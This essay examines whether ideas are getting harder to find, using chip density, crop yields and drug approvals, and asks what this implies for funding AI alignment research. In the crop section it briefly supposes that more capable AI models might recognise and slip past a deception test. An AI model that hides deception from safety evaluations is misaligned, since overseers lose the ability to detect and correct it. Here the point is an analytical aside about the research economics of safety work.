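Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the American economy as a whole, where it declined by 5.3% a year. Bloom and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chip research is less exhausted than research across the economy, because chips also improved far faster. Total factor productivity in the whole economy grew by about 1.5% a year, so each 1% of progress came with a fall of more than 3% in research productivity, compared with only 0.2% in chips. By these estimates, doubling chip density lowers research productivity by about 13%, whereas doubling the whole economy's productivity lowers it by about 90%.

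They attribute the fast fall in chip research productivity to the fast growth in research effort. Demand for better computers was so strong that firms kept adding researchers, who pushed density up and so reached the harder problems sooner. The yearly decline in a field's research productivity therefore depends on how fast people work through its problems, and we shouldn't use it to compare how depleted two fields are. A young field that grows by a quarter every year could show a steep yearly decline and still have plenty of good problems left.

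If λ is 1 and φ is 0.8, the equation also implies that density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of about 3-million-fold, had the industry kept its research effort at the 1971 level. Growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9%, so research would have become less productive measured by percentage growth. But it would have become more productive measured by transistors added, because the industry would have been adding roughly 260 times as many to a chip each year as it did at the start.

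### Percentages or transistors

The economist Brad DeLong complained about the unit of progress as soon as the draft appeared. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, found it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, and he was not surprised that it would take 25 times as many researchers as the first, the figure given in the draft.

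Research productivity has risen sharply if we measure it by the number of transistors each researcher adds to a chip. At one doubling every two years, density rose about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so did the number of transistors that the industry added to a chip each year. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each effective researcher added about 165,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971.

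*Draft for comment*, an essay written for the Roots of Progress website, makes the same objection using the example of a sales team. If a company doubles its sales every year by doubling its sales staff, its growth rate per salesperson halves each year, even though each person sells as much as before.

The essay also explains that economists chose this measure to test the assumption, in Paul Romer's influential 1990 model, that a constant number of researchers raises technology by a constant percentage each year. Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the quantity that would stay constant if that assumption were true. Their data decisively reject it, but a field can fail this test even while each of its researchers adds more every year.

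Still, measuring progress in percentages has some merit. Suppose an engineer finds a way to make every transistor 10% smaller in each direction, which makes room for 23% more of them. The discovery adds about 470 transistors to a chip with 2,000, and about 470 million to a chip with 2 billion. The second gain is a million times as large mostly because other people had already made the chip so dense, not because the engineer was more skilled.

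Chip progress seems to follow the logarithmic curve when measured in percentage growth. If research effort had grown at its later pace for long enough before 1971, total effort to date doubled about every ten years, and each doubling brought about five doublings of density. The number of density doublings per researcher-year therefore halved each time total effort doubled. This is weak support for the curve, because anything that rises steadily over time, such as a count of eclipses, can fit it when total effort grows exponentially. The same data show steeply increasing returns to total effort when progress is counted in transistors.

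### Which unit suits alignment?

Progress in alignment may mean removing a fraction of a risk, and a risk can't fall below zero. Suppose a fixed team halves the rate at which AI systems fail dangerously every two years, starting at 16%. Its research productivity is constant in percentage terms, as Romer's model assumes. But if harm is proportional to the failure rate, the team removes 8 percentage points of risk in the first two years, 4 in the next two and 2 in the two after that. Switching from percentages to fixed units therefore turns a constant return into a falling one, whereas with chips it turned a falling return into a rising one.

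Returns follow a different pattern again if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose AI systems carry out 1,000 critical tasks, each with an independent 1% chance of failure. At least one failure is then almost certain. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% barely helps, because the chance of disaster is still 99.3%. The second halving lowers that chance by about 7 percentage points, the third by 20 and the fourth by 25, after which the gains shrink. A team that halved the failure rate every two years would see its returns rise for eight years before they fell.

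Even if alignment problems got harder at the same rate as chip problems, we would need to know how much danger remains at each level of reliability to tell how fast the value of the work would fall. Nobody can measure that for the most powerful future systems.

### Are ideas scarcer, or only growth?

To see whether their case studies, such as chips, were typical, Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded American firms, using growth in sales, market value or employment as a sign of new ideas. Among 469 firms that they followed across three decades, sales growth per effective researcher fell about 9-fold. Sales growth is a much less direct measure of ideas than a count of transistors, because a firm with excellent ideas can still lose customers.

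Fort and colleagues (first released in 2025) tested this step by counting patents, and found that each unit of research was producing less growth but no fewer patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from the 2025 version. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, although the ratio varies so much that the true change could be nil. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, had tripled per dollar, which suggests that firms were not just patenting more trivial inventions. The stock-market value of the average patent had fallen. The magazine's explanation is that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas, so less productive firms keep customers they would once have lost to better firms.

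This is a serious objection to using firms' sales as a measure of ideas. It weakens the chip result much less, since poor competition between firms doesn't explain why it takes more research to fit the same percentage of extra transistors onto a chip. The two findings are also compatible. Patents, like transistors, are counted in absolute numbers, so patents per researcher can rise while percentage growth per researcher falls.

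Fort and colleagues also found that the percentage increase in patents associated with a 1% increase in a firm's research has stayed flat or risen. This measure is more relevant to the newcomer's question than any average, and it shows no evidence that firms gain less from expanding their research than they used to. The whole field may still gain less than the firm does, since a rival might have filed the same patent a month later, and then the firm's extra patent only brings the invention forward by a month.

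*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, suggests that this difference matters. It finds that the marginal return to a firm's research rose sharply while economy-wide productivity growth stagnated, and it links both to growing rivalry, in which research loses its value sooner. An AI company could likewise gain a lot from one more safety researcher who repeats what a competitor has already found but kept secret.

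*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that if each researcher simply finds less than before, the remedy is more researchers, including AI ones. If the obstacle is putting ideas to use, adding researchers will help less. Alignment could meet a similar obstacle if researchers kept finding good safety methods but developers were slow to adopt them.

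A shortage of equipment could also hold researchers back. In a 2023 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated how American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 depended on researchers and on research capital, such as laboratories and instruments. They found an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that the inputs are complements, so extra people are a poor replacement for missing equipment. They also found that patent applications per researcher, after allowing for capital, tended to rise by about 1% a year, and concluded that research capital had become scarce, not ideas.

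The 18-fold figure also doesn't separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of adding equipment. Bloom and colleagues convert all research spending into effective researchers, whether it paid for an engineer or a machine, so the chip record shows what happened as both expanded together. One more engineer with no extra equipment might have added much less than the average, while one more machine for the existing engineers might have added much more.

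## Crop yields: research that raises harvests and research that protects them

Whether research productivity is measured in percentage or absolute gains matters much less for crops than for chips. Chip density grew so much that research productivity fell steeply in percentage terms but rose steeply in transistors added. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by roughly 1.5% a year, so the same percentage gain added about twice as much yield in 2015 as in 1960.

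For each crop, Bloom and colleagues again converted public and private research spending into effective researchers. They took the average harvest per acre planted, smoothed out the effects of weather, and divided yield growth over the following five years by the number of effective researchers. Their narrow count covers only research on seeds, meaning cross-breeding and genetic modification. Their broad count adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

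| Crop | Effort, seeds only | Productivity, seeds only | Effort, with crop protection | Productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold rise | 52-fold fall | 5.3-fold rise | 12-fold fall |
| Soybeans | 23-fold rise | 19-fold fall | 7.3-fold rise | 5.8-fold fall |
| Cotton | 11-fold rise | 3.8-fold fall | 1.7-fold rise | 1.7-fold rise |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold rise | 12-fold fall | 2.0-fold rise | 3.8-fold fall |

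*Changes in research effort and research productivity, 1969 to 2009.*

If corn yields doubled over these four decades, the number of bushels each researcher added still fell about 26-fold on the narrow count and 6-fold on the broad one. For a given amount of progress, this fall is far steeper than in chips, where each doubling of density lowered research productivity by only about 13%. Corn breeders may have run through their easier problems much faster than chip engineers did. But the size of the fall depends on which research we count, and some crop research is never measured as growth in yields.

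### Where to draw the line around research

Both counts use the same yields and differ only in the research effort they include. Corn seed research grew 23-fold, while seed and protection research together grew 5.3-fold. Unless protection research shrank, seed research was therefore no more than a fifth of the combined total in 1969. Its multiple is large because it grew from a small base, much as Intel's research did.

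Both counts have problems. Bloom and colleagues include breeding for insect resistance in the narrow count but leave out research on insecticides, which may protect the same plants from the same insects. If companies moved their scientists from sprays to resistant seeds, the narrow count would rise even though no more people were working on insects. The broad count avoids this but includes herbicide research, which may partly make weeding cheaper rather than harvests larger. Both counts leave out research on machinery and farm management, which can also change yields.

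Cotton's result depends on yields as well as on the count of researchers. Based on the table, annual yield growth nearly tripled for cotton between the start and end of the period, while it fell by more than half for corn. Since cotton research grew only 1.7-fold on the broad count, the productivity of that research rose. Five-year growth rates fluctuate a good deal even after smoothing, so different start and end dates could give a different answer.

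### Running to stay in place

When farmers plant a wheat variety that resists a fungus, the strains that can still infect it spread, and the variety loses its protection. Breeders must then find a new source of resistance just to restore yields. Economists call this maintenance research. *Harvesting Prosperity*, a study of agricultural productivity, repeats a name for the problem from the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, "the curse of the Red Queen". The Red Queen is the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

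*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) describes Olmstead and Rhode's study of American wheat between 1800 and 1940. Wheat farming moved many miles north and west in that period while pests and diseases kept evolving, so farmers needed a steady supply of new varieties just to sustain yields. Slow yield growth therefore did not mean that innovation had stopped. Pests and diseases are still numerous, and the University of Twente's *The global burden of pathogens and pests on food crops* describes a study of losses to 137 of them in just five major crops.

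Sparger, Norton and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?* that about 40% of American agricultural research is maintenance research, up from about a third 25 years earlier. They expect climate change to increase the need for it.

Suppose that without any research, pests would reduce yields by 1% a year. Of 100 researchers, 40 prevent this loss and the other 60 raise yields by 1.5% a year. Each researcher therefore adds 0.025 percentage points to annual yield growth. If the pests then evolve twice as fast, 80 researchers have to work on maintenance, and the remaining 20 raise yields by only 0.5% a year. Research productivity, measured by yield growth, has fallen by two thirds. Yet yields would now fall by 2% a year without the researchers, so the team still adds 2.5 percentage points, and one more researcher would still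 add 0.025. If the pests evolved faster still, all 100 researchers might be needed to hold yields steady. Their measured productivity would be zero, although yields would fall by 2.5% a year without them.

But maintenance probably explains little of the long decline. When its share rises from a third to 40%, the share left for raising yields falls from 67% to 60%. That alone would reduce yield growth per researcher by a tenth, whereas corn's research productivity fell at least 12-fold. Sparger's estimate covers all agricultural research, so the shift within corn research could have been larger, but it would have to be far larger to explain most of the fall.

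### Knowledge that wears out

Alston and Pardey, two agricultural economists, wrote their paper as a reply to Bloom and colleagues. They accept that research effort has risen far faster than productivity growth, but they deny that this shows a decline in the productivity of researchers. Their main objection is that Bloom and colleagues treat the effect of research as almost immediate and permanent. Most empirical work instead assumes a stock of usable knowledge that research adds to and obsolescence reduces:

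K this year = (1 − δ) × K last year + R

K is the stock of knowledge, R is new research and δ is the share of knowledge that stops being useful each year. If K is 1,000 and δ is 5%, the first 50 units of research each year replace what has worn out, so 100 units of research increase the stock by 50, or 5%. Once K reaches 2,000, 100 units wear out each year and the same research only replaces them, even though every unit of research still adds one unit of knowledge. The idea production function has no term for this wear, so anyone who fits it to such a field will mistake wear for depletion.

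Alston and Pardey also object to the timing. A new variety takes years to breed, and farmers take more years to adopt it. In the models they prefer, research has no effect at first, peaks in effect after many years, and stops contributing after 35 to 50. But a delay doesn't by itself create a downward trend. If research grows by the same percentage every year, research 20 years ago is always the same fraction of research today, and dividing yield growth by either gives the same rate of decline. The delay matters if research growth sped up, because recent yields would then depend on the much smaller effort of earlier decades.

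According to Alston and Pardey, a model based on a knowledge stock follows American farm productivity much more closely than the one used by Bloom and colleagues, in which more research appears to reduce productivity. This is good evidence against assuming that research has immediate and permanent effects. It is weaker evidence that researchers are as productive as before, because knowledge-stock models usually give a dollar of research the same effect whatever year it was spent. Alston and Pardey acknowledge that this assumes constant research productivity.

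### More wheat varieties, but slower growth in yields

Alston and Pardey's evidence on wheat breeders is more direct. American farmers planted about 8 new wheat varieties a year in the mid-1950s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Yet the number of scientists breeding wheat has stayed at around 200 since 1970. Annual spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from less than $100 million in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the late 2010s. The number of new varieties per unit of knowledge stock, which they consider the best measure of input, fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and rose after about 2000.

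These figures are hard to reconcile with the 6-fold rise in wheat seed research that Bloom and colleagues report. The two groups use different data and adjust spending for different costs. If the number of breeders stayed flat while yield growth roughly halved, research productivity in wheat fell by a factor of about 2, not 12.

New crop varieties don't all represent the same amount of progress. The average age of the wheat varieties in American fields, weighted by area, fell from 16 years in 1960 to about 9 in 2019. Farmers may be switching sooner because the new varieties are better or because the old ones fail sooner, and we can't tell which by counting varieties. Breeders also produce more varieties when they fit each one to a smaller region. Wheat yields have grown by a steady number of bushels, so their percentage growth has slowed. Alston and Pardey conclude that slower yield growth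 doesn't prove that new varieties are harder to create. Higher yields could have become harder to achieve even as breeders produced more varieties.

### What a dollar of research returns

Someone deciding whether to fund crop research needs to know what the gains are worth, which yield growth per researcher doesn't show. One measure is the benefit-cost ratio, which economists calculate by adding up the benefits over future decades, giving less weight to later ones, and dividing by the cost.

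Much of this work concerns the CGIAR, an international network of research centres that helped spread the high-yielding wheat and rice of the Green Revolution. In *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Alston, Pardey and Xudong Rao converted the results of more than 400 studies of public research in low- and middle-income countries into benefit-cost ratios. The median return was about $10 for every dollar spent, both for the CGIAR and for national research programmes. At that ratio, the $65 billion the CGIAR spent between 1971 and 2018 would have brought more than $600 billion in benefits. They checked this against nine large evaluations that together found $1.8 trillion in benefits, about a quarter of which they attributed to the CGIAR. In a 2020 paper, Alston and Pardey reported a median return of around $12 per dollar for research in the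 United States.

A foundation that campaigns for agricultural research commissioned *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (2020), the full report behind the tenfold figure. Its three authors are also closely involved in most of the other reviews of these returns. The underlying studies come from many researchers, but economists may be more inclined to evaluate programmes already known for their success, which would raise the median.

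### The dispute over very high rates of return

Most of the original studies instead report an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project's benefits would equal its costs. Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2017) found that 93% of 2,829 evaluations reported one, and that these rates averaged 59.6% a year. A dollar that grew at that rate for 30 years would become about $1.2 million. In *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, which covered 2,242 evaluations, Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014) suggested that policy makers may not believe such figures, which would help explain why growth in public funding slowed in many countries.

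Even correct calculations can mislead, because people read the internal rate of return as the rate at which the original investment grows. This is true only if someone can reinvest each early benefit at the same high rate. The internal rate also tends to rank quick projects above more valuable ones. A project that costs $100 and pays $150 after one year has an internal rate of 50%, while one that costs $100 and pays $1,500 after 15 years has a rate of about 20%. But if money can otherwise earn 10% a year, the first project's payoff is worth $1.36 today for each dollar spent, and the second's is worth $3.59. Crop research is more like the second project because its benefits take a long time to arrive.

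Rao, Hurley and Pardey, in *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, recalculated the published results with a 10% discount rate and a 30-year horizon. The median internal rate of return had been 37.5% a year. Their modified rate, which assumes that people reinvest benefits at 10%, had a median of 16.4%, and the median benefit-cost ratio was 5.4. Over 30 years, a dollar grows to about $14,000 at 37.5% but only $95 at 16.4%. Research that returns $5.40 for every dollar is still an excellent investment when the alternative is a safe 10% a year.

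Benefit-cost ratios depend on the discount rate. A benefit that arrives in 20 years counts for 38% of its value at a 5% rate and 15% at a 10% rate, which is one reason not to compare ratios from different reviews too closely.

### How returns stay high while yield gains fall

Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2019), in *Are agricultural R&D returns declining and development dependent?*, found that returns are "as high as ever" after accounting for changes in how economists conduct the studies. Returns can stay this high even if each researcher adds less to yields than before.

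One reason is that a percentage gain is worth more on a larger harvest. Suppose 100 researchers raise yields by 1% when the harvest is worth $10 billion, a gain of $100 million a year, or $1 million per researcher. Later it takes 300 researchers to raise yields by 1%, but the harvest is worth $30 billion, so the gain per researcher is still $1 million. Research productivity has fallen by two thirds, but the value of each researcher's work hasn't changed. The return per dollar would fall only if researchers had become more expensive. World farm output grew by 62% between 2000 and 2024, according to Zhang (2026), in *联合国粮农组织：全球农业生产率增速降至60年来最低水平*, a Chinese news report on findings from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

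Economic studies can also count benefits that yield growth leaves out, such as lower farming costs and better grain. A study that compares the harvest from a resistant wheat with what farmers would have harvested without it counts all the losses the wheat prevented.

The benefits that economists can measure today come largely from research done decades ago, so measured returns can be high even if the returns to research have fallen recently.

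### Is agricultural research underfunded?

Alston, Pardey and Rao argue that governments should at least double the roughly $40 billion a year they spend on agricultural research. Their estimate of a tenfold return is an average over past projects, so the next dollar may return less. But doubling the budget would still be worthwhile under fairly pessimistic assumptions. If the next dollar returned only $4, and doubling the budget halved that, as it might under logarithmic returns, the last dollar of the larger budget would still return $2.

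Spending has fallen in several places. In *The case for more ag research*, an opinion piece in a livestock newspaper, Lehner (2026) notes that American public funding peaked in 2002 and has since fallen by more than 30% after inflation. The CGIAR's spending fell by 30% between 2014 and 2019. A third of national research programmes in sub-Saharan Africa spent less in 2015 than in 2000.

Growth in farm productivity has also slowed. IIASA's *Global agricultural productivity growth is in decline* (2026) reports that it is the lowest since the 1970s. According to Zhang, the FAO puts it below 0.5% a year, the lowest in 60 years, and blames climate change, new pests and diseases, and cuts in public research funding. If these explanations are right, part of the slowdown comes from doing less research and needing more maintenance, not from lower returns to each researcher. Research takes decades to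 have its full effect, so much of the damage from recent cuts may still be to come.

Some of the slowdown also comes from measuring growth in percentages. The Crawford Fund's *Global agrifood R&D slowdown and the case for doubling investment* reports that a 50% rise in world wheat yields took 12 years in the 1960s and takes 31 years now. The time would lengthen this much even if farmers added the same number of tonnes per hectare every year, provided yields had risen about 2.6-fold in between. The OECD's *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?* describes the American slowdown as relative to constant exponential growth and lists stagnant research spending as one possible cause.

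### When alignment would resemble crop research

Alignment would resemble this case if safety methods worked less well as AI models became more capable. A test that exposes deception in one generation of models might fail on the next because the newer models recognise it. Researchers would then have to replace old methods just to keep the risk from rising, and measured progress would understate their work, just as yield growth understates the work of crop protection.

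The argument from neglectedness would also change, because work that no longer helps shouldn't count towards total effort to date, even if returns are logarithmic. Suppose 1,000 alignment researchers work every year and a fifth of their usable knowledge becomes obsolete annually. The stock of usable knowledge levels off at 5,000 researcher-years, where annual losses equal annual work. After 20 years the field has done 20,000 researcher-years of work, but a newcomer adds about four times as much as they would if all that work still counted. The newcomer's contribution also becomes obsolete, so it has to be useful within a few years.

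Returns to alignment research could also stay high if more is at stake as AI systems become more capable, just as protecting crops is worth more when the harvest is larger. Preventing 1% of failures matters more when AI systems do more of the world's important work.

Alignment research would only weakly resemble crop research if researchers found methods that keep working however capable models become. Those methods would not need replacing, and the field could run out of easy problems as other fields do. Crop failures are also usually visible and limited. When a fungus overcomes a variety's resistance, farmers lose part of a harvest and breeders start on a replacement. If a safety method fails unnoticed in a very capable system, there may be no time to replace it, so alignment researchers would need to develop replacements before the old methods failed.

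## Medicine: new drugs and years of life saved per unit of research

Medical research offers a more direct test of falling returns than chips or crops, because economists can measure its progress in fixed units. Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs and years of life instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy in the United States has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, not by a steady percentage. The 80,000 Hours formula in effect uses fixed units too. Measuring progress in percentages explains part of the fall in research productivity for chips, but it couldn't explain a fall in medicine.

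### New drugs per researcher

Each year the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, approves new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient it has never approved before. Bloom and colleagues divided the number of these approvals by the industry's number of effective researchers. The spending figures behind the researcher count come from an annual survey by the drug companies' trade association. The survey includes members' research abroad but omits foreign companies' research outside the United States.

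Research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, leaving a 5-fold fall over the whole period. By these figures, companies brought out about 1.8 times as many new drugs in 2014 as in 1970. Ending the comparison in 2014 makes the fall in productivity look smaller, because that year had one of the highest numbers of approvals on record.

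Before the recovery, annual drug approvals showed very little trend for decades while research effort multiplied. As with chips, crowding alone could explain this only if λ were about zero.

A count of approvals also gives a drug that saves thousands of lives the same weight as one that slightly improves on an older treatment. It doesn't account for commercial success either, which only two or three of each year's new drugs achieve.

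### How to count years of life

To get closer to what patients gain, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved each year as the death rate from a disease fell:

years of life saved = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost by someone who dies of it × percentage fall in its death rate

The formula is easiest to derive for people who face the same risks at every age. If δ₁ is the yearly risk of dying from the disease and δ₂ is the risk of dying from anything else, life expectancy is 1 ÷ (δ₁ + δ₂). A small fall in δ₁, written −dδ₁, then raises life expectancy by:

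[δ₁ ÷ (δ₁ + δ₂)] × [1 ÷ (δ₁ + δ₂)] × [−dδ₁ ÷ δ₁]

The three brackets match the three factors above. A more general version also allows the risks to vary with age.

Suppose a disease causes 25% of deaths, each of its victims loses 20 years of life, and its death rate falls by 2% in a year. The gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.02, or 0.1 years of life per person, which is 100 years for every 1,000 people.

The same percentage fall in a disease's death rate saves fewer years of life once research has already lowered that rate. If the death rate from this disease halved, it would cause only 14% of deaths, and in the simple model a further 2% fall would save about a third fewer years than a 2% fall before the halving. Measured research productivity would therefore drop even if the next advance were no harder to make.

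Effort was harder to measure because research spending is difficult to split by disease, so Bloom and colleagues counted the papers on each disease in PubMed, a database of medical publications. They separately counted the papers on clinical trials, which test treatments on patients. Both counts are used to measure research effort, though other economists often treat papers as the output of research. If researchers now publish more papers each than they used to, this method overstates the rise in effort and the fall in productivity.

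| Disease | Rise in papers | Fall in years saved per paper | Rise in trial papers | Fall in years saved per trial paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold |

For all cancers together, the years of life saved annually nearly tripled over the period. Productivity fell 4.8-fold if effort is measured by trial papers, but 1.2-fold if it is measured by all papers, because trial papers multiplied four times as much as papers in general. Neither measure is clearly right. Trials are the last stage of research, so counting only trials leaves out the laboratory work that produced the treatments. But counting all papers includes a lot of work that could not have saved anyone within the period.

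For heart disease, the years of life saved annually showed no large trend. Research productivity therefore fell by almost exactly the same factor as research effort rose, whichever measure of effort we use.

### Cancer research became more productive before it became less so

Research productivity for all cancers and for breast cancer rose until the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985, more than 8 years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each trial paper on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over 1. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than 1 over the same period. Productivity for all cancers fell 4.8-fold from 1975 to 2006, so it must have been between 5 and 6 years per trial paper in 1975, and rose by roughly half by 1985.

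Data from that decade alone would show increasing returns. Bloom and colleagues conclude that, at least in some areas, new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

MacAskill explains the S-curve by saying that the first people to take up a problem don't know what to do. That explanation fits this case badly, because cancer research was already decades old in 1975. Delay may explain some of the rise. Treatments take years to reach most patients, so doctors in the 1980s could have been applying discoveries from the 1960s, but the calculation compares the lives saved in a year with papers from about the same time.

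Earlier diagnosis may explain more of the apparent surge in years saved. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues used the proportion of patients aged 50 and over who die within five years of diagnosis. Suppose a woman's breast cancer will kill her at 70 whatever her doctors do. She counts as a death within five years if they find it when she is 67, but as a survivor if they find it when she is 64. Breast screening spread in the United States during the 1980s, so the estimates may overstate the surge.

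The heart disease figures use deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64, which avoids this problem. The years of life saved rose and fell several times without an overall trend. The cancer figures are still a measured case of productivity rising in an established field, but they are averages, so we can't tell from them whether an extra cancer researcher in 1980 would have added more than one in 1975.

### Eroom's law

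The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted research dollars halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold fall overall. Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, another post on the blog Soft Machines, puts the average research cost of a new drug at $2.17 billion by 2010, including the cost of failures. A hundredfold fall would put the 1950 cost at about $22 million in the same money.

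Halving every nine years would give a 17-fold fall between 1970 and 2007, more than the 11-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found. They adjusted spending for wages rather than prices, which would account for the difference if skilled wages rose about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than prices.

The decline is puzzling because many of the industry's tools improved greatly over the same period. In the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell points out that DNA sequencing, automated compound screening and computer-aided drug design all spread through the industry or became far cheaper. Sequencing improved even faster than computer chips. Yet the FDA kept approving 20 to 30 drugs a year, and the cost of developing each one kept rising.

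### Four proposed causes

In 2012, Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes of the decline. Scannell later told Pablo Lubroth in an interview that these were still broadly the right explanation for the decline up to 2010.

One difficulty is that new drugs must compete with old ones. This has been called the "better than the Beatles" problem, because it is as if every new song had to beat the Beatles' back catalogue. When a drug's patent expires, other companies sell equally effective copies, called generics, often at about a tenth of the original price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% now. A new blood-pressure drug that would have been a major advance in 1960 may therefore add little today, and companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

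This rising standard has the same effect as depletion, because past discoveries make it harder to find a new drug worth adding, even if good ideas are no scarcer than before. Productivity has fallen partly because earlier research succeeded so well, and patients still have all the old drugs.

Another cause is what Scannell and his colleagues called the "cautious regulator". The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, and later scandals added requirements that regulators rarely relaxed. Stricter requirements raise the cost of each approval regardless of how many researchers there are or how much they have discovered, so they lower the constant α in the idea production function. One new law would cause a single drop in productivity, so regulation can explain sixty years of decline only if the rules kept getting stricter.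 Some of the extra spending also made drugs safer, which a count of new drugs doesn't measure. Scannell doubts that most people would want to go back to 1950, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material".

The "throw money at it" tendency is drug companies' habit of responding to problems by adding staff and money, partly because drug research had always paid well and partly because a large budget was a sign of status. If this were the main cause of the fall in research productivity, companies could cut their research staff heavily and lose few drugs. Scannell thinks the habit has probably weakened since financial returns began to fall around 2000.

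Jack Scannell sees crowding in cancer research today. High prices for cancer drugs have attracted so much money that many companies pursue the same few biological targets. About 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he told Lubroth that this crowding has arguably raised failure rates, though he had not seen a proper analysis.

As the last cause, Scannell and his colleagues proposed the "basic research–brute force bias", the industry's tendency to put too much faith in molecular biology and in testing huge numbers of compounds. About 90% of projects that reach human trials fail, although the drugs presumably worked in earlier tests on animals and cells. The success rate in human trials stayed flat for fifty years while laboratory tools improved.

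Scannell's later work explains how this could happen. Raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the results in patients by about 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds. In a simplified calculation where quality and test scores both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best-scoring compound is the correlation multiplied by the highest score. The highest of 10,000 scores is typically 3.85 standard deviations above average, and the highest of 100 is 2.51. The best-scoring of 10,000 compounds is therefore expected to be 0.77 standard deviations better than average if the correlation is 0.2, while the best-scoring of only 100 is expected to be 0.75 better if the correlation is 0.3.

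So companies could make screening vastly cheaper and still become less productive if their tests became slightly less reliable. Scannell argues in the OECD essay that tests did become less reliable, because of past success. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so they led to good drugs, which became cheap generics and left little reason to keep searching in those areas. Laboratory models imitate the remaining diseases badly. In his view, researchers have used up the diseases that are easy to study, but there are still plenty of untried chemical compounds and biological targets.

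Better disease models would help everyone, but a company that pays for one can't keep most of the benefit. Once an early trial reveals which target the model identified, competitors can make their own drugs against it.

### What a crowded disease area does to success rates

We can't tell from Eroom's law how much each cause contributed, but data on individual drugs help somewhat. In *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005) followed about 1,900 compounds from more than 900 firms between 1988 and 2000. They asked whether a drug did better when the industry had more experience in its disease area, measured as a running total of earlier compounds.

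When the industry as a whole had more experience, drugs were more likely to pass phase 1 trials, which test safety, but less likely to pass phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works. Danzon and colleagues suggest that firms learn from one another how to test safety. In the later phases, they suggest, the FDA may demand more in areas with many competing drugs (a rising standard), or firms there may have to attempt harder targets (depletion). The measure of experience is cumulative, so it is a poor guide to how many firms were competing at the time.

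Research with a low success rate may still be a good investment. Success rates were lower in disease areas where the average drug sold more, as expected if firms accept a higher risk of failure when a success would earn more. Newcomers to such an area would fail more often than their predecessors, but each success could be worth more.

By contrast, firms that had developed more drugs of all kinds did better in the later phases, though each additional drug helped less than the one before.

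### Why the decline stopped

The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to its *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The agency has averaged about 47 approvals a year since 2016 and 38 a year since 2007, which implies about 29 a year from 2007 to 2015. Its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025.

Spending has also grown. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and has been roughly flat since. The recovery in the data of Bloom and colleagues, from an 11-fold fall to a 5-fold one, looks stronger partly because it is measured from the low point in 2007 to a very good year.

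Of the new methods, genetics is the most likely to have helped. When a fault in a single gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build laboratory models that imitate it fairly well. This improves the tests, which according to Scannell matters more than testing more compounds. Genetic methods have been much less useful for common diseases in which no single gene plays a large part.

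Companies have therefore moved towards drugs for smaller groups of patients. Half of the drugs the FDA approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which each affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Its approvals in 2026 include treatments for Menkes disease, Alexander disease and Hunter syndrome. They also include two drugs, approved five weeks apart, for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, an extremely rare condition in which soft tissue turns to bone.

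The number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose. Suppose an industry used to produce 20 drugs a year for 100,000 patients each and now produces 40 for 30,000 each. Its output has doubled, but the number of people each year's drugs could help has fallen from 2 million to 1.2 million. That could still be an improvement if the new patients previously had no treatment.

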